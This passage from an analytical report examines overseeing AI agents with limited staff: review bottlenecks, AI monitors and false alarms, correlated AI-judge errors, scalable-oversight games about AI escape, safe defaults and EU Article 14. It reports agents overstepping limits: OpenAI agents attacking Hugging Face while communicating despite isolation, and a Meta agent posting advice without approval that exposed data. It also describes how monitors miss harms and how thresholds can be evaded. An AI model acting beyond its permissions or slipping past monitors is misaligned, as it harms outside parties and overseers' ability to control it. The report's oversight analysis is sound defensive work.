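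The revert rate makes such a severe decline less likely, because developers would probably notice many of those 19 changes and undo them. But it is poor evidence about faults that take a year to surface, such as security holes, or that developers fix with a new change rather than a revert. If output doubles, even a constant revert rate means about twice as many reverts. The results from He and colleagues count against the claim that doubling output must overwhelm reviewers, but they don't establish that reviewers still catch the same share of errors.

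Anthropic's workforce report has similar results. Code commits per engineer rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026. The company found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written code in how often people later deleted it, removed it because of bugs or reversed it. It also followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who didn't, and output rose sharply among the adopters. But the adopters chose to use the agents, and they may already have been more productive or had larger projects. The quality measures have the same weakness as the revert rate, because they depend on somebody finding the fault.

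A larger increase may be harder to handle. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The article connects this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a change takes two days to write and one to review, writing it instantly makes the process only three times as fast, and the reviewer is then busy all the time.

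A review bottleneck is safer than careless approval because it holds back code that no one has reviewed. But managers can see the delay and will want to shorten it, and they may not notice if reviews get worse.

### When checking costs more than doing

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human verification will become the scarce input as AI makes other work cheap. In their account, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as AI improves, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. As this gap widens, agents can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

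Suppose an AI draft of a contract costs $50 and a lawyer's review costs $20. The review is 29% of the total cost. If the draft's cost falls to $1, the review becomes 95% of the total, even though the lawyer's work hasn't changed. A company can then save more money only by making reviews faster or less frequent.

Skipping the check may even be profitable when it is bad for everyone together. Checking is worthwhile for a firm if

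chance of an error × loss to the firm > cost of the check

assuming that the check catches every error. If one contract in 100 has an error that does $10,000 of harm, a check prevents an average loss of $100 and is worth paying $50 for. But if customers bear 70% of the harm, the firm saves only $30 and does better by skipping it. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of gap between private and public interest to encourage firms to use work that nobody has verified.

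They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink, because AI takes over the junior work that gives people experience. Anthropic's hiring fits this prediction. The share of junior employees among its new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%, and around a third of the machine-learning managers it surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI. Diario TI rightly cautions that the change in hiring alone does not prove that AI was the cause. If other companies did the same, the effect on the number of experts would take years to appear, as in the earlier example of a profession that halves its intake.

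The argument is theoretical, and it is weakest where checking is easy. A sudoku takes minutes to solve and seconds to check. Software tests can run thousands of times without a person, and a shop that sends socks in the wrong colour will hear from the customer without having to check the order itself. Checking still takes a lot of effort when good and bad results look alike for a long time, as with a legal clause that matters only in a dispute, or the fly experiment whose answer happened to be right.

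Verification can also come to take less human time. Better records could cut the half-hour needed to audit the trivia question to a few minutes, and AI systems can do some of the checking. Catalini and colleagues accept that society could benefit greatly if verification grew along with what agents can do. Their paper is therefore best read as an argument for investing in verification before it runs short, since firms that don't bear the full cost of errors have too little reason to do so.

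### How long failures went unnoticed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their computer security skills. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after this discovery.

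METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One person spending 20 seconds on each would have needed almost 400 hours to read them all. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

A shortage of staff probably wasn't the main cause. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so any message between them was a sign that something was wrong, and nobody had to read all 70,000 to see it. One person with a reliable alert could have stopped the test, while even a hundred reviewers without one might have missed the messages. The number of agents would have mattered more once the investigation began and people had to work out which agents had done what.

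In March 2026, Meta exposed internal data to engineers for about two hours after an employee followed an AI agent's wrong advice, according to TechCrunch's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents* (2026). The employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had the agent analyse it. The agent posted an answer without the colleague's permission. When the employee followed the advice, engineers gained access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta treated the exposure as a serious security incident.

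A staff shortage does not explain this incident either. Two people were directly involved. The agent skipped one person's approval, and the other trusted its advice and acted on it despite having the chance to question it. Hiring more engineers would have done little to prevent the incident, but a second check before anyone widened access to sensitive data might have.

The difference between two hours and nine days probably depends more on where the harm occurred than on how many people were on duty. Meta's data was exposed inside Meta, where its own staff could find and fix the problem. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, which could see the intrusion but could not easily tell whose agents were responsible. Even with extra staff, a company whose agents can reach outside systems therefore needs a record of which agent contacted which system, and someone who can search it when an outsider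 complains.

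## Using AI systems to check other AI systems

An AI monitor can read every action an agent takes, even when there are far too many for people to read. Under the usual proposal, which Anthropic already follows, automated monitors examine everything and people review only what the monitors flag. Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, though developers report limits to what this can reveal.

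### False alarms and missed harm

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Reviewers then receive nine real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, and the monitor misses one harmful action. At two minutes a flag, the review takes about 34 hours a day, which is full-time work for four or five people. Reviewing all 100,000 actions at the same pace would take more than 3,300 hours, so the monitor cuts review time by about 99%.

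The reviewers still have to pick out the few real cases among the flags, and people do this kind of task badly. Only one flag in 112 is real, and volunteers in the earlier search experiment missed 30% of the tools when one image in 100 contained one. If the reviewers missed real cases at the same rate, they would catch about six of the nine that the monitor flagged, so the monitor and the reviewers together would stop about six in ten harmful actions.

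Making the agents safer would hardly reduce the work of reviewing alarms. If only one action a day were harmful, people would still get about 1,000 false alarms, because safe actions trigger them. Doubling the number of agents would double the false alarms, however well the agents behaved.

A monitor usually gives each action a risk score, and the company chooses the score above which a person must review the action. The table assumes that the scores of safe and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the middle row matches the example.

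| Safe actions flagged | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed per day | False alarms per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 3 | 100 | 4 hours |
| 1% | 90% | 1 | 1,000 | 34 hours |
| 10% | 99% | 0.1 | 10,000 | 334 hours |

Going from the top row to the middle one takes about 15 hours of review for each extra harmful action caught, and going from the middle row to the bottom one takes over 300. That much review could be worthwhile if the action is a transfer of a million pounds, but not if it is a rude email. A small team may not have time for it. Two people who spent every minute of an eight-hour day on flags could read 480, which in this model means catching at most 84% of the harmful actions.

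Computer security teams have worked with such alarms for years. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of people in these teams experience burnout.

One remedy is to have a second, more thorough monitor recheck what the first one flags. If it kept 90% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, people would get about 58 flags a day, eight of them real, and could read them in two hours. Checking in two stages also saves computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed to screen its models' outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what looked risky. The two-stage check saves less human time if the second monitor wrongly flags the same harmless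 actions as the first.

### How well AI reviewers find bugs

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI code reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had found and fixed. The best reviewer caught 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. A model from the same developer had caught 47.7% five months earlier.

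The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had noticed before accepting the code change, but only 64.2% of those that people found later. The bugs that human reviewers missed were also harder for the AI to catch. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code, where spotting a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

The benchmark counts known bugs but doesn't measure the effort wasted on useless comments. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested. It also raised many issues they had not, of which about 40% were meaningful. An AI reviewer can therefore find issues that people miss, but a person has to pick out the meaningful ones. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers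 who received AI-written reviews found additional minor faults but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

### Overseeing a stronger system

Scalable oversight methods use weaker overseers, human or AI, to supervise stronger systems. In debate, one of the best-known methods, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer, because each debater can point out the other's mistakes.

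Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how large a gap in ability oversight can bridge. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If G and H are their ratings at the game, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

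With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower it wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's rating at a particular game from its general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. In their account, general ability makes no difference to the game rating below some minimum, just as a cleverer toddler is no better at chess. Above that minimum, the rating rises in a straight line with general ability until more ability stops helping, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses. If the line is steeper for Guards (the overseeing models) than for Houdinis (the models trying to evade oversight), oversight gets easier as both improve.

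| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate seems to do best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

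These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Each small step is easier than one big one, but every step must succeed. Four steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 41% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps from their fitted lines but did not run such a chain.

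The Backdoor Code estimate is especially uncertain. In the games played, even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than 50% of the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10% figure seems to depend on extrapolating to stronger models. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

The results may not carry over to real oversight for several reasons. The models had been told to deceive, and in Wargames another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The backdoors were often obvious to humans. A real monitor might have better tools than the Guards did, but its task would be harder in another way, because it sees thousands of harmless actions for each harmful one, while every game contained an opponent to find. The percentages are poor forecasts, but the differences between games suggest that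 a method that works for one kind of task may fail for another.

### Trials with human judges

Debates between AI systems have helped people judge answers more accurately in some experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

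The starting figure is low because, by design, about half the judges began with a false belief. With two answers to choose from, 57.6% is only about eight points better than guessing. The single adviser also had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a worse source than most systems people use.

AI judges gained less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, found that AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Whether a weaker AI model can replace a person as judge therefore seems to depend on the model and the subject.

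Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic situation, in which people knew that the AI system was usually right. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a model that got 75% of them right. Showing them arguments for both answers did not help overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. In another study, people researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. A company could mistake this confidence for evidence that the answers had passed a check.

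### Sending people the uncertain cases

A monitor can also send people the cases it is least sure about, rather than those it considers most dangerous. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for only those 280 sentences, 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

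Giving the raters web pages and quotations the AI had found raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%. Part of that gain may have come from practice, since some raters had taken part in an earlier round. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. By a later round the raters had improved so much that the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A company that gives its reviewers an AI assistant would therefore need to keep testing whether the assistant helps.

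*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up also led by Rishub Jain, covered a wider range of tasks and found much smaller gains. Sending uncertain cases to people raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect sorting could have added no more than 8.9 percentage points. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor basis for choosing which cases to send to people.

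Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the cases where the AI was least confident, mostly because they accepted correct suggestions more often. They did not become significantly better at overruling wrong ones. Splitting a task into smaller questions helped with long documents but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the questions covered the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

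A monitor's confidence is useful for dividing work between the monitor and human reviewers only if it is lower when the monitor is wrong. A company can test this on past cases with known answers before deciding which cases reviewers will no longer see.

### When AI reviewers make the same mistakes

Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful actions will both miss only 1%. If they fail on the same cases, they still miss 10% between them, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between,

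share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven families, which had to judge how one sentence related to another. It averaged 0.39. At that level, two reviewers who each miss 10% would both miss about 4.5%. Kohli also used a formula from survey statistics,

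effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the errors may have been fair readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct.

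Other measurements also suggest that AI models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate their shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

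Better models may share more of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even between models from different companies. Accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so the total number they share can still fall. But an AI judge tends to overrate a weaker model because it marks their shared wrong answers as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

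Whether a panel is still worth having depends on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges beat every member despite being equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors were less correlated across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

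In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three versions failed on 131. That is a large improvement, but the vote would have failed on fewer than one input on average if the versions had failed independently.

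Adding reviewers can also be expensive for a small gain. In the code-review benchmark, using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Prompting a single agent to explore the code more improved detection by 5.8% and cost 10% more.

Shared errors are most dangerous when the monitor resembles the agent it checks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this with a ratio:

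monitor's miss rate on the agent's own faults / its miss rate on faults from elsewhere

If a monitor misses 10% of the faults that testers plant but 40% of those the agent makes itself, a company that tested only with planted faults would underestimate how often its monitor misses the agent's own faults by a factor of four. Ghanem claims more broadly that models which write, defend and test software will fail together across all three jobs, but this is a hypothesis that nobody has directly measured.

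Ordinary software tests and code analysers are less likely to share a language model's blind spots, but they find only the kinds of fault they were designed to find. People probably share fewer of those blind spots too, unless they read the AI's judgement before forming their own.

### The human work that remains

People still have to decide what the monitors should look for. As Ghanem argues, a monitor can check whether an agent followed a rule but not whether the rule is right. If a shop lets its agent refund anything under £50 without questions, a monitor that enforces this rule will approve 30 refunds of £49 to the same customer. Someone at the shop has to notice the gap and change the rule. Clearer rules may also reduce shared errors, since many of the failures that Ron and colleagues' programs shared came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

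Disputed cases need reviewers who know the subject. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a bank uses AI agents to take on new clients, and a monitor flags an agent's decision. A reviewer must then work out whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. Jain and colleagues expect people to still be needed for such work because people's values change, and an AI system is unlikely to know what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

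The monitors also need maintenance, starting with regular measurement of how much they miss. Checking a random sample of unflagged actions is a slow way to measure this. In the example of 100,000 actions a day, about 99,000 are unflagged, and one of those is harmful. A team that read 1,000 unflagged actions every day, which would take 33 hours of work, would find a missed case about once every 100 days.

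Testing the monitor with planted harmful actions is much faster. If it catches 90 of 100, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 95%, provided the planted actions resemble the ones agents take. Someone who knows the work has to write these actions, and write new ones when the agents get a new tool. The company also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model behind the monitor or the agents, because the mistakes the two models share may change.

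## Design rules and laws for oversight with limited staff

An organisation that cannot hire more overseers can still decide which actions they review, how fast requests arrive, and what its machines do when nobody responds. It can also test whether reviewers still catch errors and whether anyone could take over by hand. Laws on oversight mostly describe what overseers must be able to do and rarely specify how many are required.

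### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

The simplest way to save reviewers' time is to stop sending them actions that can do little harm. Managers sort actions in advance by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The system then takes low-damage, reversible actions without waiting for approval, but needs approval for those that could do serious, permanent damage. A person may check a sample of the unapproved actions later.

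Suppose a reviewer has one hour a day to check an AI agent's work. Each day the agent makes 10 payments to new suppliers and 300 edits to a draft catalogue, and 2% of each are wrong. Each payment takes three minutes to check, and a wrong one loses €5,000. Each edit takes one minute to check, and a wrong one costs €10 to fix later. A reviewer who checks all the payments first and catches every error prevents an average loss of about €1,000 a day. Checking the actions in order of arrival, the same reviewer would get through 18% of them and prevent a loss of about €190.

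An action should count as reversible only after someone has tried reversing it, because it is easy to overestimate how much can be undone. In the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. They also cite a benchmark in which agents lost the confirmation that an action had gone through and tried again. In 53% of trials, this duplicated the action's effect on an outside system, as when a customer pays twice.

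An agent can also get around a threshold even if no one intends it. If orders of €50,000 or more need approval, it could place three orders of €20,000 without approval. A weekly limit on the total per supplier would prevent this.

### Sorting by the system's confidence

When all the cases are of one kind, managers can instead send people the ones the AI is least sure about. A comparison in *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, shows how much review time depends on how reliable that confidence is. The study tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One audit asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated how confident it was, and any case below a cut-off counted as going to a clinician.

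Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. On 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, despite being slightly more accurate on its own.

The combined reliability is

share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

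Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time. They chose each cut-off using half the cases, aiming for 81% to leave a margin, and tested it on the other half. If cases had been picked at random, reviewers would have needed to check nearly half of either system's cases to reach 81%. Using Sonnet 5's stated confidence cut the share of cases needing review by about 19 percentage points, while using GPT-5.4's cut it by only about eight.

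The 90% reviewer accuracy is a guess because no clinician reviewed these cases, and it seems high given how often the radiologists accepted wrong AI ratings. If reviewers were right only 80% of the time, Sonnet 5's combined reliability would fall by about three points. The target is also low for medicine, since the figures imply that roughly a quarter of unreviewed audits would still be wrong.

A system can also meet a target set for all cases together while failing on the rare, costly ones. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) studies a method that gives each case a set of plausible labels and sends the case to a person unless the set has exactly one label. The usual version guarantees that the set will contain the right label in, say, 90% of cases. Out of 1,000 card payments with 60 frauds, a system could meet that guarantee by including the right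 label for 902 of the 940 honest payments and none of the frauds.

This was close to what happened in the worst of their 15 datasets, where the method covered under 1% of the rare cases. Setting a separate cut-off for each label raised coverage of rare cases by an average of 61.7 percentage points. Singh and colleagues also derive the most that a review can cost and still be worthwhile:

maximum cost of a review = saving in error costs per case / share of cases reviewed

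If reviewing 10% of payments cuts the average cost of errors from €2.00 to €0.80 per payment, it is worth spending up to €12 on each review. This limit is calculated as if reviewers made no mistakes, so the real limit is lower.

### Capping the load

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes a fixed cap on the total time reviewers spend on review each week. It was written for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can use AI to send in more work. An office would plot its staff's workload against their error rate and set the cap below the point where errors start to rise. The paper cites evidence that rushing reviewers lowers the quality of their work. When a promotion leaves patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

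The backlog follows the earlier equation for human review, but is measured in hours of work instead of items. Reviewers stop when they reach the weekly cap and carry unfinished work into the next week, so review time never exceeds the cap. To keep the queue short, the office must also control how much work it admits. If admitted work never exceeds the cap by more than a total of B hours over any run of weeks, the backlog never grows by more than B hours. For example, an office that starts with 20 hours of work waiting and keeps B to 30 will never have more than 50 hours waiting. If admitted work exceeds the cap on average, the backlog grows without limit.

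Under the proposal, each verified person could submit a set number of ordinary-sized items directly. Extra or unusually large items would join the same queue only after the submitter had met a time requirement. The paper's example is two hours of supervised waiting at an office, rising to 16 hours for an item that scores eight times the size threshold. The paper does not recommend this method, which would be hard on disabled people and anyone living far away. It uses the example only to show that such a requirement can work without anyone judging the content. If a fair requirement cannot hold demand down, the office must use quotas or a lottery, or accept a growing queue.

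Some such rationing is unavoidable if work grows much faster than staff. Suppose an office has just enough reviewers and demand grows by 30% a year. With the same staff, it can admit 27% of that year's work after five years and 7% after ten. Doubling the number of reviewers would postpone the problem by only 2.6 years.

*Flow-by-Flow* is a theoretical paper, with no data from an office that has tried its approach. In its simulations, overload came a median of three years later with submission limits and the size-based price than with stronger review alone. In most runs, that advantage disappeared if submitters learned to get around the size measure within about six years. Caps can also fail in court. The US patent office limited applicants to 25 claims as of right in 2007, but withdrew the rule in 2009 after a legal challenge.

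A company that runs its own agents has the easier option of slowing them down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an organisation can act alone on a whole system when it governs every agent in it, but not once other organisations' agents take part. If three reviewers can settle 30 requests an hour and the agents send 45, pausing 40% of the agents cuts requests to 27. The company immediately loses 40% of the agents' output, while it might never have noticed the errors it avoids. Managers will therefore feel pressure to raise the cap on agent activity or to reclassify actions so that fewer need review. It helps if the person who sets the cap is not responsible for the agents' output.

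### Safe defaults

A safe default is what a system does when no person answers in time, chosen to limit harm. Refusing to act is the better default if

chance the action is wrong × loss if it goes ahead > chance it is right × loss from blocking it

Suppose 1% of an agent's large orders are mistakes costing €50,000 each, and blocking a good order costs €200. Letting an unanswered order through then loses €500 on average and blocking it loses €198, so the system should block it. Suppose instead that 5% of automated housing payments are wrong, at £400 each, and missing a rightful payment costs a tenant £1,000 in debts and fees. Paying then loses £20 on average and withholding payment loses £950, so the system should pay and let someone check later.

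| Setting | Default when nobody answers | What it protects | What it can obstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wants to delete customer records | Wait | The records | The rest of the task |
| A robotaxi cannot interpret a junction | Stop | Its passengers | Ambulances behind it |
| A bank sees an unusual card payment | Decline | The customer's savings | A traveller paying for a hotel |
| A benefits system finds conflicting income records | Keep paying until someone checks | The household's income | Recovery of overpayments |

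The right default can change within one journey. A robotaxi can stop in a car park without bothering anyone, but it blocks the road if it stops in a traffic lane. A system with several defaults and a rule for choosing among them is safer than one that always stops, though the rule can select the wrong default.

A default also does nothing if the system fails to detect that it needs help. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls it a mistake to assume that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations. Its example is Babylon Health's symptom checker, an AI tool used in Britain's National Health Service. In 2018 the healthcare regulator described cases in which the tool had missed serious conditions, such as heart attacks. The EDPS recommends guardrails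 that halt or modify a system's actions outside the conditions it can handle.

When staff are short, a default meant for exceptions can end up routinely deciding requests. In the earlier queue with nine reviewers, 39% of requests had no decision after ten minutes, so a ten-minute default would have decided all of those. Managers should count how often the default applies. The count is easy to keep, and a rise is an early sign that reviewers are falling behind.

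### Planted errors

Planted errors are mistakes added to a reviewer's normal work to measure how many the reviewer catches. In airport X-ray screening, software already adds weapons to images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The planted command that 86% of Anthropic's testers failed to reject was a one-time test of this kind. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends regular audits with planted errors to check whether a cap on review time has become too high.

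A few planted errors are not enough to measure one reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 17 of 20, the true rate could be from about 62% to 97%. If a team catches 85 of 100, its true rate is probably between 77% and 91%, which is precise enough to notice a serious decline. At two minutes each, 100 planted errors take a little over three hours to review.

Planting errors may also help reviewers catch real ones. If ten of 1,000 requests are harmful, adding 40 plants raises the share of bad requests from 1% to nearly 5%, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Telling reviewers immediately whether they caught a plant also gives them the feedback that kept Mackworth's watchers accurate. The evidence for both effects comes from short laboratory tasks, so it doesn't show that the benefit would last for months in an office. The measured rate applies only while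 the planting continues, because reviewers who see fewer errors may start to miss more.

The main danger is that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran only generic checks and missed defects that produced no visible failure, yet felt confident. They would have scored well on planted errors that cause an obvious crash. Reviewers may also learn to recognise a tester's habits, so several people should write the planted errors. If a reviewer approves one, the system must discard it without carrying it out.

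### Rehearsed manual operation and reserve staff

A manual drill, on the real system or a simulator, tests whether people can take over when the automation fails. A colleague times how long they take to notice the problem and regain control. The result is most useful when compared with the reversibility window. If a wrong price starts to cost a shop money after five minutes and staff need 12 minutes to correct it, the shop needs an automatic stop as well as practice.

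Two hours of drills a month for each of eight operators comes to 16 hours, or only about 1% of their working time. Choosing what to rehearse is harder than finding the time. Routine manual flying preserved pilots' handling skills better than their ability to diagnose a failed instrument, so operators who repeat the same easy exercise can score well and still be poorly prepared. A drill announced a week ahead also leaves out the hardest part, noticing that something is wrong.

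People cannot train for a fault nobody has told them about. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had little information about the system and inadequate training, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. These problems contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

Reserve staff are trained people who can fill in when others are absent or demand surges. Suppose a control room needs eight operators on a shift and each is absent 5% of the time. If it schedules ten, it will be short on about one shift in 87, or about once a month with three shifts a day. Scheduling twelve reduces that to about once in five years.

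That calculation assumes that absences are unrelated, which is wrong in an epidemic or a strike. New York's grid operator housed its staff on site because of the risk that many operators would fall ill together. A reserve is also smaller than it appears if two departments count the same people, or if its members haven't done the work for years. Regular shifts keep reserves in practice but take some time from their other jobs.

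### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including ones that rank job applicants, assess people's credit or help control power supplies. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. The oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

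These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The stand-alone rules would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

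Article 14 specifies a number of people in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The article doesn't limit how many matches the two people may check in a day or set a minimum time for each. At two minutes per match, they could confirm 240 in eight hours, and at 12 seconds, 2,400. Anyone who thought 12 seconds was too short would have to argue that the oversight was not "effective".

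*Flow-by-Flow* similarly criticizes oversight rules in general for specifying what reviewers must do but not how review capacity will keep up with the volume of work. Lawmakers can set a workload limit. For example, US federal rules for medical laboratories allow one person to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which leaves just under five minutes a slide. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each examiner based on performance, and recheck at least 10% of the slides judged normal.

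Smear slides each take a fairly standard amount of work to check, but an AI agent's request can take ten seconds or two hours. A legal cap on the number of requests would therefore be too strict for some work and too loose for the rest. A more practical law might require each organisation to measure how long a proper review takes, set its own limit and show inspectors how often it exceeds that limit. An organisation could still define a proper review as a short one, but planted errors would help an inspector detect this.

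### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The EDPS report lists 12 assumptions that it considers mistaken. The two about the technology are that a system will stay within the conditions its designers planned for and that it will hand over unusual cases. Seven are about how people and systems work together, such as the assumptions that automation does not influence human judgement, that people have the authority and means to override it, and that explanations improve oversight. The last three are that overseers know what to do, can do it and have suitable intentions.

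A decision can still count as automated when a human supervises it. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the rating. They may have agreed with it rather than deferred to it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor advises treating such a system as automated where staff rely heavily on it. The EU's highest court took a similar view in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

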